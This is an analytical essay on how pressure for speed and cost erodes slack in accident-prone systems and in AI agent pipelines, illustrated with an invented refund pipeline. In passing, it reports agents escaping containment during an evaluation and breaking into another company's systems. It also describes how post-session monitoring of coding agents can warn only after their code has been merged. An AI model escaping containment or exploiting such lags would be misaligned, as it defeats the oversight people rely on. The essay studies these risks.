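# How pressure for speed and low cost removes slack from deployed AI agent pipelines

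## Slack, tight coupling and the parts of an agent pipeline

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and does it with software tools that can search a database, run a command, send a message or move money. An agent pipeline is a chain of steps in which such models plan, call tools and act on real systems, with or without people between the steps. Slack is the spare time, capacity, alternatives or authority to stop that lets someone notice a fault and handle it before it spreads. An hour's wait before a payment goes out can be slack, and so can a reviewer's free afternoon.

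Both cost money, so some writers on accidents expect pressure for speed and low cost to use up slack. Others reply that many of the checks companies drop caught little anyway, and still others say an organization can keep slack if it decides to pay for it. The vocabulary for this debate comes largely from the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who built a general theory of accidents starting from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

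### Perrow's two dimensions

Small faults, each with its own backup, sometimes bring down a whole plant. Perrow attributed this partly to interactive complexity, the property of a system whose parts can affect one another in ways its designers did not foresee. In *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984, Perrow (1999) describes a tanker that grazed a submerged wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to open where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped in, thinned in the heat, and leaked past the packing around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The tank and the engine interacted only because they were close together, which no designer had intended. Perrow's other sources of complexity are parts that share a cause of failure, feedback loops, instruments that show the system's state only indirectly, and processes that nobody fully understands.

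The rest of the answer is tight coupling, which Perrow defines as having "no slack or buffer or give between two items", so that what happens in one directly affects the other. *When Accidents Are Normal*, HiddenCove's essay on governing digital systems, quotes this definition. (A buffer is a store of time, work or material between two steps that absorbs a delay or a fault.) In the book, Perrow lists the features of a tightly coupled system. Its processes, such as chemical reactions, cannot wait until somebody has time for them. The steps come in a fixed order, and only one method leads to the result. The system has little to spare in supplies, equipment or staff. Designers have to build in any buffers, backups and substitutes beforehand, because operators have little chance to improvise them once trouble has begun. Perrow uses "slack" narrowly in this list, for spare supplies and people,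 and broadly in the definition, for any give between two steps. The broad sense is more useful for pipelines.

Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* describes dams as tightly coupled because their operators cannot isolate a failed component, and the failure sets off others. A university is loosely coupled because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher, retract or delay a mistaken decision, and let students master the material by different paths. Perrow charted some two dozen kinds of system by how tightly coupled they are and by whether their interactions are linear or complex. Dams are tightly coupled but linear, since an engineer can understand what has gone wrong even when it is too late to correct it. Universities are complex but loosely coupled, and assembly lines are linear and loosely coupled. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow expects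 them to have what he calls normal accidents, in which small failures interact in a way nobody anticipated and cascade before anyone can work out what is happening. He calls these accidents normal because their possibility is inherent in the system, though he thinks they are rare.

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticizes Perrow's chart for defining both dimensions vaguely and for rating whole industries although designs within an industry differ. It also objects that accident rates do not follow his ratings. Commercial aircraft, which he rates as tightly coupled and complex, have a remarkably low accident rate, while mining, which he rates much lower on both dimensions, has long been dangerous. The paper also cites a footnote in which Perrow admits that he may have inferred the coupling of some systems from a rough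 idea of how often they fail, which would make the scheme circular.

The complaint about accident rates is weaker than it looks, because Perrow's theory concerns accidents that arise from interacting failures, and he attributes the losses in mining to single-component failures, which are far more common. The complaint about design is stronger, but Perrow can accept it. Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because engineers deliberately loosened its coupling by dividing the airspace into sectors, limiting the handoffs between them and keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake in time. Perrow gives much the same account, and in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012) he recommends building systems from modules so that a failure in one does not spread to the rest. AI agents as a class therefore have no fixed place on Perrow's chart, and each design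 has to be classified separately.

### A refund in six stages

Take an invented but ordinary case, an online shop that uses an agent pipeline to handle requests for refunds.

1. **Plan.** A model reads the customer's message and sets out what needs doing.
2. **Look up records.** The pipeline fetches the order, the delivery status and the payment history.
3. **Draft a decision.** A model proposes to refund all, part or none of the price, and writes out a reason.
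4. **Automated check.** A program tests the draft against fixed rules, for instance that no refund may exceed what the customer paid.
5. **Human approval.** An employee reads the draft and allows or refuses it.
6. **Payment.** The pipeline instructs the bank or card company to send the money.

The stages of this pipeline may share data in ways that don't appear on a diagram, where the pipeline looks as linear as an assembly line. If one customer record feeds the draft, the automated check and the approver's screen, a wrong entry in that record affects all three. The approver reads a summary written by a model and never sees the parcel. If the pipeline also writes notes into the customer's file, and a model treats one of those notes as established fact the next month, the result is a feedback loop that the list of stages doesn't show.

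AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a note on Perrow's book from a US government patient-safety site, describes tightly coupled processes as intrinsically time-dependent, meaning that once started, they must finish within a certain period. A refund hardly fits this description, unlike a hospital or a reactor, because it can wait until tomorrow. If a refund pipeline cannot wait, somebody built it that way or promised a customer that it would not. Only the payment stage is close to irreversible, because recalling money is much harder than not sending it.

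Slack in this pipeline can take several forms that serve different purposes, and the simplest is time. Tilcsik writes in *The paradox of progress* that nobody in a tightly coupled system can call a time-out, step back to find the fault and then return to fix it. An hour between approval and payment gives the shop that time-out, so an employee who notices a run of identical refunds to one address can still cancel them.

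Spare reviewer capacity is different from the time allowed for each request. The queue may allow a full day for each refund, but an approver who is already busy every minute has no time for an unusual case. When requests surge, she can let the queue grow or read each draft faster, and if the shop has promised quick refunds, she in effect has to read faster.

A second independent check might compare the draft with the card company's ledger instead of the shop's customer record. An alternative route matters when a stage fails completely. If the lookup stops working, for example, the pipeline can hand the case to a person who telephones the warehouse. Without that route, the shop must either halt all refunds or pay them on a guess.

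Authority to stop the pipeline is the form of slack least visible on a diagram. The approver can refuse one refund, but she may not be allowed to halt the whole pipeline when several drafts look strange in the same way. Perrow describes a dilemma about where such decisions should be made. Tight coupling calls for central decisions, because events move fast and only the top of the organization sees the whole system. Complex interactions call for local decisions, because the people close to the work are the ones who can make sense of an unexpected combination of small failures. If a company lets only a manager stop the pipeline, it has chosen central control, and the approver has to report her suspicion to the manager before the pipeline can be stopped.

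Slack has an advantage over rules and alarms because it can help against errors that nobody predicted. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every cause of sinking. An hour's delay likewise helps against errors of any origin, including those the programmers of an automated check did not think of, provided that someone is looking for them during that hour.

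### Waste, redundancy and organizational slack

That proviso also separates slack from waste. A draft's overnight wait in a queue is slack if an employee goes through the queue in the morning and has the power to remove items. If nobody can see into the queue or act on it, the customer waits and the shop gains no protection. On a day without faults, the two waits look identical on a time sheet. Systems Guild, a consultancy, says that old-guard industrial managers follow an unspoken rule that slack is waste, and responds that slack is time for thinking. *In praise of slack* (2001), a management article, describes it as time and people that an organization does not constantly hold to measures of short-term efficiency. A manager can't use either description to decide which idle hours to keep, because she would need to know what would have gone wrong without them, and firms seldom record the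 accidents they avoided.

Redundancy is a second part or check that does the same job as the first in case the first fails. It supplies slack only under some conditions. If a shop runs two automated checks a fraction of a second apart, both reading the same customer record, and nobody can hold the payment when they disagree, the pipeline has redundancy but almost no slack. An hour's delay before payment adds slack without duplicating any part or check.

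Redundant parts can also fail together. The space shuttle Challenger had two O-rings, rubber seals in a joint of its booster rocket, and Leveson and colleagues recount how the failure of the primary ring caused the secondary to fail. Decision makers had also believed that a launch in cold weather was safe because there was a second ring. An approver may likewise trust a draft because it has already passed the automated check. Dulac and colleagues rank redundancy among the least effective and most costly approaches to safety, and prefer to remove a hazard or loosen the coupling. One such measure in the refund case would be a low limit on what the pipeline may pay out by itself.

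Economists and management scholars use "organizational slack" in another sense. The term comes from Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), which treats a firm as a coalition of groups with conflicting interests. Suzuki, following the book, defines organizational slack as the gap between the resources a firm has and the payments it must make to keep the coalition together. Examples include dividends higher than shareholders require and wages higher than the firm needs to pay to keep its staff. Pitelis (2007), in *A note on Cyert and March (1963) and Penrose (1959)*, also finds in the book the claims that success tends to generate slack and that slack softens the problems of scarcity, so that a firm can fund projects it would otherwise turn down. Friedberg, in *Resilience and lean, just-in-time management*, stresses that organizational slack includes hidden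 reserves, which let people escape the constraints that management sets for them.

Organizational slack can pay for a second reviewer or a slower payment run, but a firm can also spend it on generous dividends, which won't stop a mistaken refund. Even a firm with plenty of organizational slack may keep every approver fully busy. Conversely, a poor firm may have slack in its payment process because its old software sends payments slowly.

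### Retries and nightly batches

Two common mechanisms don't fit the definition neatly. One is the retry, an instruction to repeat a failed call to a tool after a short wait. Suppose the order database stops responding for two seconds. The lookup stage waits, repeats the call and succeeds, and the customer never learns of the fault. The retry is clearly a buffer against a brief failure like this, but nobody will notice the failure unless the program logs it.

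Retries that absorb a short failure can spread a longer one from stage to stage. For example, the database might slow down for an hour because too many programs are querying it. If each lookup allows three retries, a request that keeps failing produces four calls instead of one. If the agent also repeats the whole lookup stage three times when it fails, one refund can produce sixteen calls. Every pipeline that depends on the database does the same, and the extra load keeps it from recovering. Retries at the payment stage are also risky because the bank may have sent the money and only the confirmation got lost. A second attempt then pays the customer twice unless the bank recognizes the repeat.

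A retry therefore provides slack in outages shorter than the period it covers, but adds coupling in longer ones. Engineers can improve retries by lengthening the wait after each attempt and by handing the case to a person after a set number of attempts. Slack therefore has to be defined relative to a particular fault.

Many offices collect the day's payments in a file and send it to the bank at night. Suppose the shop does this because its accounting software has always worked that way, and nobody ever thought of it as a safety measure. The nightly batch still counts as slack, because the definition depends on what a delay allows people to do, whatever its origin. A refund approved at ten in the morning does not leave until night, so anyone who spots an error in the afternoon can take the refund out of the file. But customers have to wait for their money, and an error in the program that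 builds the file can spoil a whole day's payments.

No one defends the batch. If the shop moves to instant payment, the project plan will list faster refunds and happier customers, but it probably won't mention that the shop loses the afternoon in which it catches mistakes. HiddenCove describes a parallel in drug manufacturing. Producers introduced real-time release of batches to cut the cost of holding stock, but this also removed the pause in which quality staff could investigate an ambiguous result before committing to the product.

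### Designed-in and fortuitous buffers

In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow distinguishes buffers that somebody designed in from fortuitous ones, which happen to be available when something goes wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island kept coolant moving with two pumps that nobody had designed for cooling the core. One failed quickly, but the other ran for days, until natural circulation could take over. Perrow says tightly coupled systems like that plant offer few such chances, while loosely coupled systems offer many more. He observes that designers of loosely coupled systems therefore typically count on fortuitous buffers as their safety margin and neglect to design in even quite obvious ones.

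Office work is full of fortuitous buffers. Before the shop had a pipeline, a clerk typed each refund into the payment system by hand. She had typed thousands of them, so a figure with an extra zero looked odd to her. Or she remembered that the same customer had written last week. She could leave the form on her desk and ask a colleague at lunch. None of this was in her job description. As Perrow would expect, the shop had never written a rule to catch the extra zero, because somebody had always caught it.

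When the shop automates the typing, it replaces the task in the job description, but it also unintentionally removes the chance for someone to notice problems while typing. People in the old office could improvise protection, so the office got by with few designed-in checks. The automated shop inherits few such checks, and somebody must now think of the protection in advance. Tilcsik describes a similar change at dams. A dam tender used to walk up to the crest, open a gate and see whether the right gate was moving. Operators now oversee several dams from a remote control room and depend on sensors and screens for what the tender saw while opening the gate.

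Accidental buffers like the clerk are unreliable. She had bad days, and the shop never recorded what she caught, so it cannot know whether she caught one error a week or one a year. The pipeline's designers can restore some of her work as explicit rules, which apply the same way every day. Perrow came to think that there might be more unplanned protection than his theory implied. When many computers failed because of the date change in 2000, the failures stayed isolated, and he concluded in his encyclopedia article that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. He credited the testing and repair beforehand and everyone's alertness to failures, but also the loose connections between systems, which let people find alternatives that no engineer planned. He thought his original theory still applied within a single hard-wired system. A refund pipeline that runs from message to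 payment without a pause is hard-wired in that sense, even when the company around it is not, and the people who might improvise a remedy may first hear of the fault from a customer or the bank.

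## The case that economic pressure uses up slack

When the online shop replaces its nightly payment file with instant refunds, it loses an afternoon in which to catch mistakes, although nobody there wanted less protection. Several accident researchers think such losses are the normal result of production pressure, the pressure on people in an organization to deliver more, faster or more cheaply. They draw on Perrow, although he claims less than they do.

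### Perrow on economy and throughput

According to Perrow's *Accidents, Normal*, some processes work only with complex interactions, while in other cases designers accept such interactions for efficiency. Tight coupling may also be necessary for the cheapest operation and the highest throughput. His example is the American nuclear plant. Power companies adopted a reactor design from the navy, whose reactors were smaller and did not have to run at huge output for long periods. They then enlarged it for economies of scale, to a size that Perrow considers unsafe. He adds that Canadian reactors are reportedly more forgiving but far less efficient. In this example, the designers left slack out of the plant from the start.

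Production pressure also affects plants that already exist. The accidents Perrow describes happen when several small failures interact, and hurried or untrained crews cause more small failures. The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of failures, since ten failures can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190. Few of those pairs will be dangerous, but nobody knows beforehand which ones. Perrow points to petrochemical plants, where accidents had been rising, apparently because owners hired outside contractors for maintenance. The contractors' inexperienced and badly paid workers did the most dangerous jobs, and the industry's safety statistics did not include their deaths.

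He expected the pressure to grow because more of the risky systems in the United States were privately owned, and competition pushed owners to run them "hotter, faster, bigger". He also blamed deregulated markets, regulators who had not kept up, and owners' ability to leave part of the cost of accidents to the public.

Perrow qualifies these claims heavily. He writes that the typical system accident happens without any production pressure and without anyone doing anything seriously wrong. He does not count Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl or the Exxon Valdez oil spill as system accidents, because in each case people made large, avoidable mistakes. Production pressure therefore mainly explains ordinary, preventable failures. He also says that almost all the systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have since become simpler or looser. Examples include air traffic control and the jet engine,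 which has fewer complex interactions than the piston engine it replaced. Perrow thus gives a motive for tight coupling and explains how haste makes it worse, but he does not claim that slack must disappear.

### From daily savings to lost slack

Other writers supply the steps needed to turn Perrow's remarks into a general argument. Slack costs money every day but helps only on the rare day when something goes wrong. Managers have to answer for the daily cost. When they remove some slack and no accident follows, they take this as proof that they never needed it. A company that is slow to cut slack also has to compete with companies that have already cut theirs.

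The best-known account of how managers' attention to cost affects safety is *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. He imagines people at work moving about in a space with three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the limit of acceptable performance, beyond which an error or accident may follow. Managers push for efficiency, away from economic failure, while workers look for ways to get the job done with less effort. People also keep trying small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules, and the two pressures steer these variations toward the limit of acceptable performance.

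In the refund shop, the finance department wants fewer approvers and the approver wants less tedious reading. If she starts reading only the model's summary of each case, both get what they want, but the pipeline becomes less safe without either having asked for that.

Layers of protection make the movement harder to see, because when someone neglects one safeguard, the others still work and nothing visible happens. Rasmussen concludes that how far one person can safely go depends on what other people have already neglected. If the refund shop's approver already trusts the automated check, and a programmer then relaxes that check because a person reads every draft, the shop is left with two weak checks.

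Rasmussen's own example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. Added equipment and overloaded trucks had made the ship less stable. Managers had moved it to a port with a different berth, which changed the docking procedure, and the crew worked under time pressure. People in separate departments had each tried to save costs, and none could see how their decisions combined. He says court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl show the same gradual movement toward an accident. Rasmussen and Perrow agree that Bhopal and Chernobyl were not chance combinations of innocent failures, but only Rasmussen identifies cost pressure as the common cause.

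Individual workers face a similar choice many times a day. Erik Hollnagel, one of the founders of resilience engineering, called it the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, because the faster people complete their tasks, the less thorough they can be with each one. *Caveat promptor*, a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, applies this to software engineers who review code written by AI agents. If reviewing the code takes as long as writing it, the agent has saved no time, so engineers have a reason to review less. They may read everything closely at first, then learn where the agents usually go wrong and concentrate on those places. Eventually a fault gets through and contributes to an incident. Managers remind everyone to be careful, but this changes nothing because engineers still have the same incentive to review less.

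The post reports no measurements. In its story, thoroughness is sacrificed because the company adopted the agents to save time, an outcome that doesn't follow from the trade-off alone. It may even be sensible for a reviewer to concentrate on known trouble spots, until the agents begin to fail somewhere else.

### A jackscrew and its grease

People can easily see what they save, but not how much safety they give up to save it. Dekker calls this a feedback imbalance in *Why we need new accident models*. A flight crew knows at once that it has arrived early, but nobody can measure how much safety it sacrificed to do so, and a safe landing makes the crew's decision look safe.

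Dekker's main case is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in 2000. A long screw in the tail, the jackscrew, turned inside a nut to tilt the horizontal tailplane. Without enough grease, the thread of the nut wore away, and when the thread failed, the pilots could no longer control the plane. Mechanics protected the assembly by greasing it and by measuring the play between nut and screw to see how far the thread had worn. Over three decades, they came to do both much less often.

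| Year | Flight hours between greasings | Flight hours between wear checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s, manufacturer's advice | 300–350 | 3,600 |
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1987 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | about 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | about 6,400 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | about 6,400 |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | about 9,550 |

After 1985, no single change lengthened the greasing interval by more than about 60 percent, but together the changes made it more than three and a half times as long. The regulator agreed to the changes in the wear checks, and nobody broke a rule. Nobody had to record the measured wear, so the airline could not have noticed a trend. At the last check, in 1997, the measured wear was exactly at the permitted limit. A repeat check gave a better figure, and the airline put the plane back into service with the old parts. Dekker calls this drift, a series of small departures from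 safe practice, each of which seems justified because nothing went wrong after the last.

The case is less tidy than the table suggests, because someone may have skipped the previous greasing or done it badly. The recovered jackscrew showed no sign of adequate greasing at that interval, and it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. But the longer interval made such a lapse matter more. One missed greasing would have left the screw without fresh grease for about 600 hours under the original advice, compared with about 5,100 hours by 1996. The short interval had been slack against this kind of lapse, though it would have looked like waste to a maintenance planner who assumed that mechanics always did the job.

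### A quiet year as evidence

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, described what she called the normalization of deviance, in which people come to treat a departure from safety norms as normal because it repeatedly causes no harm. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recounts that engineers had openly documented erosion of the shuttle's O-rings on earlier flights, and that each safe return made the next approval easier. The launch had been delayed several times. By the eve of the launch, the engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that flying was unsafe, whereas NASA had once required proof that it was safe. On Vaughan's account, the managers sincerely believed that the launch was safe.

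A good record is poor evidence that removing a check was safe. Suppose the refund shop has a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of a ruinous error, and dropping human approval raises this to 1 in 200. The chance of a year without such an error falls only from 98.8 percent to 94.2 percent. The manager should expect a quiet year either way, so she can learn almost nothing from one about whether the risk has risen fivefold, but she can see the saving in her payroll after one month.

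She may still have been right to drop the approval. If doing so saves $3,000 a month and raises the monthly risk of the error by 0.4 percentage points, she comes out ahead on average unless the error would cost more than $750,000. But she cannot learn the size of that increase from her own experience in any reasonable time.

Perrow gives a real example of how long luck can last. After the gas leak at Bhopal, which killed at least 4,000 people, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over twenty years that could have been as deadly. None was, because a catastrophe also requires conditions such as the wrong wind and a crowd nearby that has had no warning. Managers of a plant that had such a release could easily have concluded that their safeguards worked.

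### Better technology and faster rivals

David Woods, an American safety researcher, doubts that better technology eases the pressure for long, even when it makes work both faster and more thorough. According to his "law of stretched systems", which he takes from Larry Hirschhorn, organizations use each improvement to do more work or to work faster, until the system is again running at capacity. Perrow had similarly remarked in *Normal Accidents* that safety devices often merely let the people in charge run a system faster or in worse weather. If a new model halves the share of wrong refund drafts, the shop could give its approver more time for each doubtful case. But if the shop instead processes four times as many refunds, the number of wrong drafts doubles.

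"Law" is a strong word for this, because Woods and Hirschhorn generalize from cases and neither states how quickly an organization uses up a gain or when it might keep one. In the slide set *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) applies similar worries to AI. He lists pressure to deploy more autonomous systems among the forces that destabilize organizations, and warns that current practice is heading for "safety and systems engineering malpractice". His evidence comes from aviation, where Rayo and colleagues re-examined eighteen incidents and accidents and found that links between automated systems could spread failures from one to another. Automation could also misbehave in busy phases of a flight, when the crew had less time to diagnose the problem than they expected. These findings show the danger of too little slack in automated systems, but they don't establish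 whether anyone had removed it to save money.

Rasmussen thinks competition seldom lets a company keep its slack, since commercial success often means working at the fringes of accepted practice. Barkett and colleagues give Boeing as an example. When Airbus announced a new version of its A320, Boeing decided to modify the old 737, which was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft and spared its customers expensive simulator training. The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. During development, Boeing gave this software more authority and made it depend on a single sensor, giving up the redundancy of a second one while hurrying to answer Airbus. Faulty sensor data then led to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

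### A bank's lending center

Nearly all of this evidence comes from accident investigations, which begin with a disaster and work backward. In *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, Oliva and Sterman (2001) studied the loss of slack in an office where there had been no accident. They built a mathematical model of a consumer lending center at a major British bank and fitted it using statistical estimates, interviews, observation and the bank's archives. The model included the center's rules for planning staffing, using overtime, delivering the service and setting quality goals.

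When demand rises temporarily, a lending center cannot hire and train people immediately. Staff can work longer hours or spend less time on each order. Spending less time clears the backlog, so managers see little sign that the center is short of people. Meanwhile, everyone gradually comes to believe that an order needs only the shorter time. Oliva and Sterman found that temporary increases in demand led in this way to permanently lower service standards and lost revenue.

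As a hypothetical example of the ratchet, suppose ten employees each work 40 hours a week and together handle 400 orders, spending an hour on each. Orders rise to 500, and the time per order falls to 48 minutes. When orders return to 400, the staff could go back to spending an hour on each. But if managers now plan for 48 minutes, they will conclude that eight employees are enough. Once two people have left, the remaining eight can't spend an hour on each order, even though demand is the same as it was at the start.

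Oliva and Sterman attribute the pattern partly to the nature of services. Staff produce a service while the customer receives it, so they cannot build up a stock in quiet weeks. Its quality is hard to see, and labor is the main cost. The same is true when a person approves refunds or reads an agent's code. Approvers cannot review requests before they arrive, and a hasty approval looks the same in the log as a careful one.

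The study is limited as evidence about accidents because it covers one center and measures service and revenue. The claim that whole industries fall into the same cycle is a hypothesis that one bank cannot confirm. But the study does support the most important part of the argument here, that slack can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. The bank also lost money, so pressure for throughput can evidently use up slack even when keeping it would have been more profitable.

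### AI developers

Barkett and colleagues extend the argument to the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. They draw four mechanisms from the Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing cases: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy (the division of labor keeps warnings from the people who could act on them), and the erosion of independent oversight. They claim that all four are at work in AI companies today, and that a company can therefore complete every safety process it has and still drift toward failure.

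The evidence varies in quality. As evidence of weak oversight, Barkett and colleagues point out that developers write, carry out and enforce the safety policies meant to restrain them, which anyone can verify from the policies. For structural secrecy, they cite safety researchers who resigned and said publicly that their employers put products first. This is real testimony, though it comes from people who had chosen to leave. The evidence for production pressure is weaker. Barkett and colleagues claim that those who urge caution now carry the burden of proof, but they support this with works such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published eight years before ChatGPT, and cite no record of an actual release decision. They also cite OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped containment during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident shows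 that containment failed, but does not by itself show that years of small concessions had weakened it.

Barkett and colleagues say their evidence is equally consistent with normalization and with organizations learning under difficult conditions. They chose their historical cases because investigators had documented them well, so the cases can show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. They also concede that AI developers are much more aware of such dangers than NASA or Boeing were.

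The paper is about AI developers, and a shop that runs a refund pipeline is a different kind of organization with much less at stake. But the shop's safety process can also continue after it has stopped protecting anything. Its pipeline diagram will still show a human approval step when the approver has only seconds to review each draft.

### Hindsight, refutation and counterexamples

Drift is easy to recognize in hindsight. Dekker himself says that investigators easily find the holes in a system's defenses after an accident, but that the people inside the system could not see them. Perrow adds that if investigators find conditions A and B at a plant that had an accident, they blame A and B, but nobody inspects the plants that had A and B and no accident. Airlines may have lengthened many other maintenance intervals over the same decades without harm, so we can't tell from Dekker's case what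 share of such extensions were mistakes.

The best reply separates the loss of slack from the accident that may follow it. People could see before the crash that the greasing interval had grown from 300 hours to 2,550, and needed hindsight only to know that this was dangerous. Researchers can therefore test whether pressure uses up slack by measuring slack before and after the pressure rises, which is roughly what Oliva and Sterman did. Barkett and colleagues have proposed another test but not yet run it. Changes to companies' safety policies should follow new safety information if the companies are learning, but should follow competitors' moves and become more permissive if deviance is becoming normal. One could check a pipeline's change history in the same way, to see whether the company dropped an approval step after counting what the step had caught or after a rival promised faster refunds.

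Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, shares Leveson and colleagues' complaint that Perrow's definitions are vague, and objects that this makes the theory hard to test. Its alleged circularity makes testing harder still. If a tightly coupled plant has an accident, the theory explains it, and if the plant runs for forty years without one, the theory explains that too, since such accidents are rare. Three Mile Island can likewise be explained in more than one way. Perrow attributes the accident to four failures that interacted in an unforeseen way, whereas Barkett and colleagues emphasize years of informal workarounds among the operators. Barkett and colleagues call the two readings complementary, and the accident alone gives no reason to prefer either.

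Perrow replies in *Accidents, Normal* that researchers have begun to measure complexity and coupling. He cites Wolf and Berniker, who developed measures of both for the petroleum industry and whose results, he says, support and even extend his theory. This is a fair reply to the charge that nobody can test the theory, although it comes from the theory's author and concerns a single industry. It does little to support the economic argument, because Wolf and Berniker tested Perrow's classification of systems, not whether competition makes companies choose tighter coupling.

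Perrow's own examples of loosening are harder to answer. If almost all risky systems have become simpler or looser over time, many of them in competitive industries, then pressure for economy does not always remove slack. Sometimes the more economical design is also the safer one, as may have been true of the jet engine. Perrow replies that risky systems have grown in number and scale, so there can be more accidents even while each system improves. He notes that the accident rate in civil aviation has fallen, but still expects the growth of air travel to keep producing crashes. This growth may explain why accidents continue, but it doesn't show that slack always shrinks.

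Rasmussen's model fits these examples better because it describes pressures without predicting a fixed outcome. He writes that safety campaigns can push people back from the limit of acceptable performance, but only while someone keeps them up, since the pressure to save money and effort never stops. This supports a more modest claim, that economic pressure uses up slack unless something opposes it about as persistently. Aviation has strong opposing pressure because crashes are public and frighten customers. When a refund pipeline occasionally overpays by $40, no one is alarmed, and the shop may not even find out.

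## What speed and cost targets remove from a pipeline

Suppose the manager of the online shop sets a target for faster and cheaper refunds. In this invented example, planning takes 4 seconds, looking up records 6, drafting 10 and the automated check 3, for a total of 23 seconds. At the shop's present volume, each case then waits 24 minutes for the approver, who spends an average of 6 minutes on it. The software therefore accounts for about 1 percent of the half hour between the customer's message and the payment. Making every model twice as fast would save the customer less than 12 seconds. To meet an ambitious target, the manager has to change how much the approver reads or whether the payment waits for her at all.

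### Ways to save time and money

Running steps in parallel usually removes little slack. The lookup stage makes three queries of 2 seconds each, for the order, the delivery and the payment history. If the pipeline sends them together, the stage takes 2 seconds instead of 6. The queries don't change any data, so the only loss is that the pipeline can't stop after the first one if the order doesn't exist. Parallel steps that interpret evidence are riskier. If one model judges whether the parcel arrived while another works out the amount, neither can use the other's result, and a misreading that the second model might have caught ends up in the draft.

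The pipeline can also start a step before the previous check has finished. It might prepare the payment instruction during the 3 seconds of the automated check and delete it if the draft fails. The shop keeps its slack as long as it can discard the early work. But if the early step is an email telling the customer that the money is on its way, the shop has promised the refund before anyone has approved it, and the approver has a reason to let a doubtful case pass.

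Checking after the action saves far more. The shop pays the refund after 23 seconds, and the approver reads the case that afternoon. She can still spot a run of bad refunds and stop the next one, but she can't prevent the payment she is reading about. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) find the same weakness in a hypothetical AI developer, based on public documents, whose agents write code for the company itself. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that examines an agent's session after it ends, so the monitor's risk score may arrive after a reviewer has merged the agent's code into the codebase. Even if every part of the monitoring works correctly, the order to stop the agent can come too late because the warning sat in a queue or the decision took too long. Carlucci and colleagues did not observe any company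 at work, so they can say how this might happen but not how often it does.

If the approver reads a sample of one case in five, the shop needs only a fifth of her time, but the other four cases go out without human review. The sample still lets the shop estimate how often its drafts are wrong, which it couldn't do if it dropped the review altogether.

Cutting retries saves time only when a call fails. Suppose each call to the delivery company's system has an independent one in twenty chance of failing. With three retries, about 6 calls in a million still fail, and with one retry, 2,500 in a million do. The pipeline can hand those failed calls to a person, which adds to that person's work, or it can draft a decision without knowing whether the parcel arrived. In a long outage, as with the overloaded order database, fewer retries can add slack.

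A timeout is the longest a stage will wait for an answer. Shortening it saves time in the same way, and the risk depends on what the pipeline does when no answer comes. If it counts a missing answer from the automated check as a pass, cases go through without that check just when the system is overloaded. If it counts a missing answer as a failure and sends the case to the approver, the shop keeps the protection but saves less time.

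Smaller models cost less and answer faster. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed teams whose agents were serving real users. One team sent simple subtasks to small models and kept a powerful one for complex reasoning. This removes no slack if the small models do those subtasks equally well. But if a team replaces its drafting model with a weaker one and the share of wrong drafts rises from 2 to 3 percent, later checks have to catch 50 percent more errors. Those checks may also be poorly suited to the new model. Carlucci and colleagues warn that when a company upgrades its model overnight, its monitoring still reflects the old model's behavior. Switching to a cheaper model could create the same mismatch.

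Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used the strongest models they could get, because running them cost very little compared with paying the experts whose work they supported. Where that is true, a manager will save more by cutting reviewers' hours than by using cheaper models.

Some speed and cost measures remove no slack. The shop's refund rules are the same for every case, so the pipeline can process the text once and cache the result, which means storing it for reuse. One interviewed team used caching, among other techniques, for a voice agent that had to answer at the speed of conversation. Caching customer records is less safe because an outdated record could introduce the same error into both the draft and the automated check.

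The shop can also use the time it saves to check its work. If caching and parallel queries cut the software's part from 23 seconds to 13, the pipeline could use the 10 seconds saved to compare each draft with the card company's ledger, and customers would wait no longer than before. Woods's law of stretched systems predicts that the shop will use the time to process more refunds instead.

### The queue in front of the approver

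How long a refund waits depends mainly on how busy the approver is. Let τ (tau) be the average number of minutes she spends on a case, and let ρ (rho) be her utilization, the share of her time in use, which equals τ times the number of cases arriving per minute. The mean wait before she opens a case is

wait = ρτ / (1 − ρ)

The formula assumes one reviewer and cases that arrive at random around a steady average. It also assumes nobody withdraws a case from the queue and review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. If τ is 6 minutes, the reviewer can handle 10 cases an hour.

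| Cases per hour | Utilization | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 24 minutes |
| 9.5 | 95% | 114 minutes |
| 12 | more than 100% | grows without limit |

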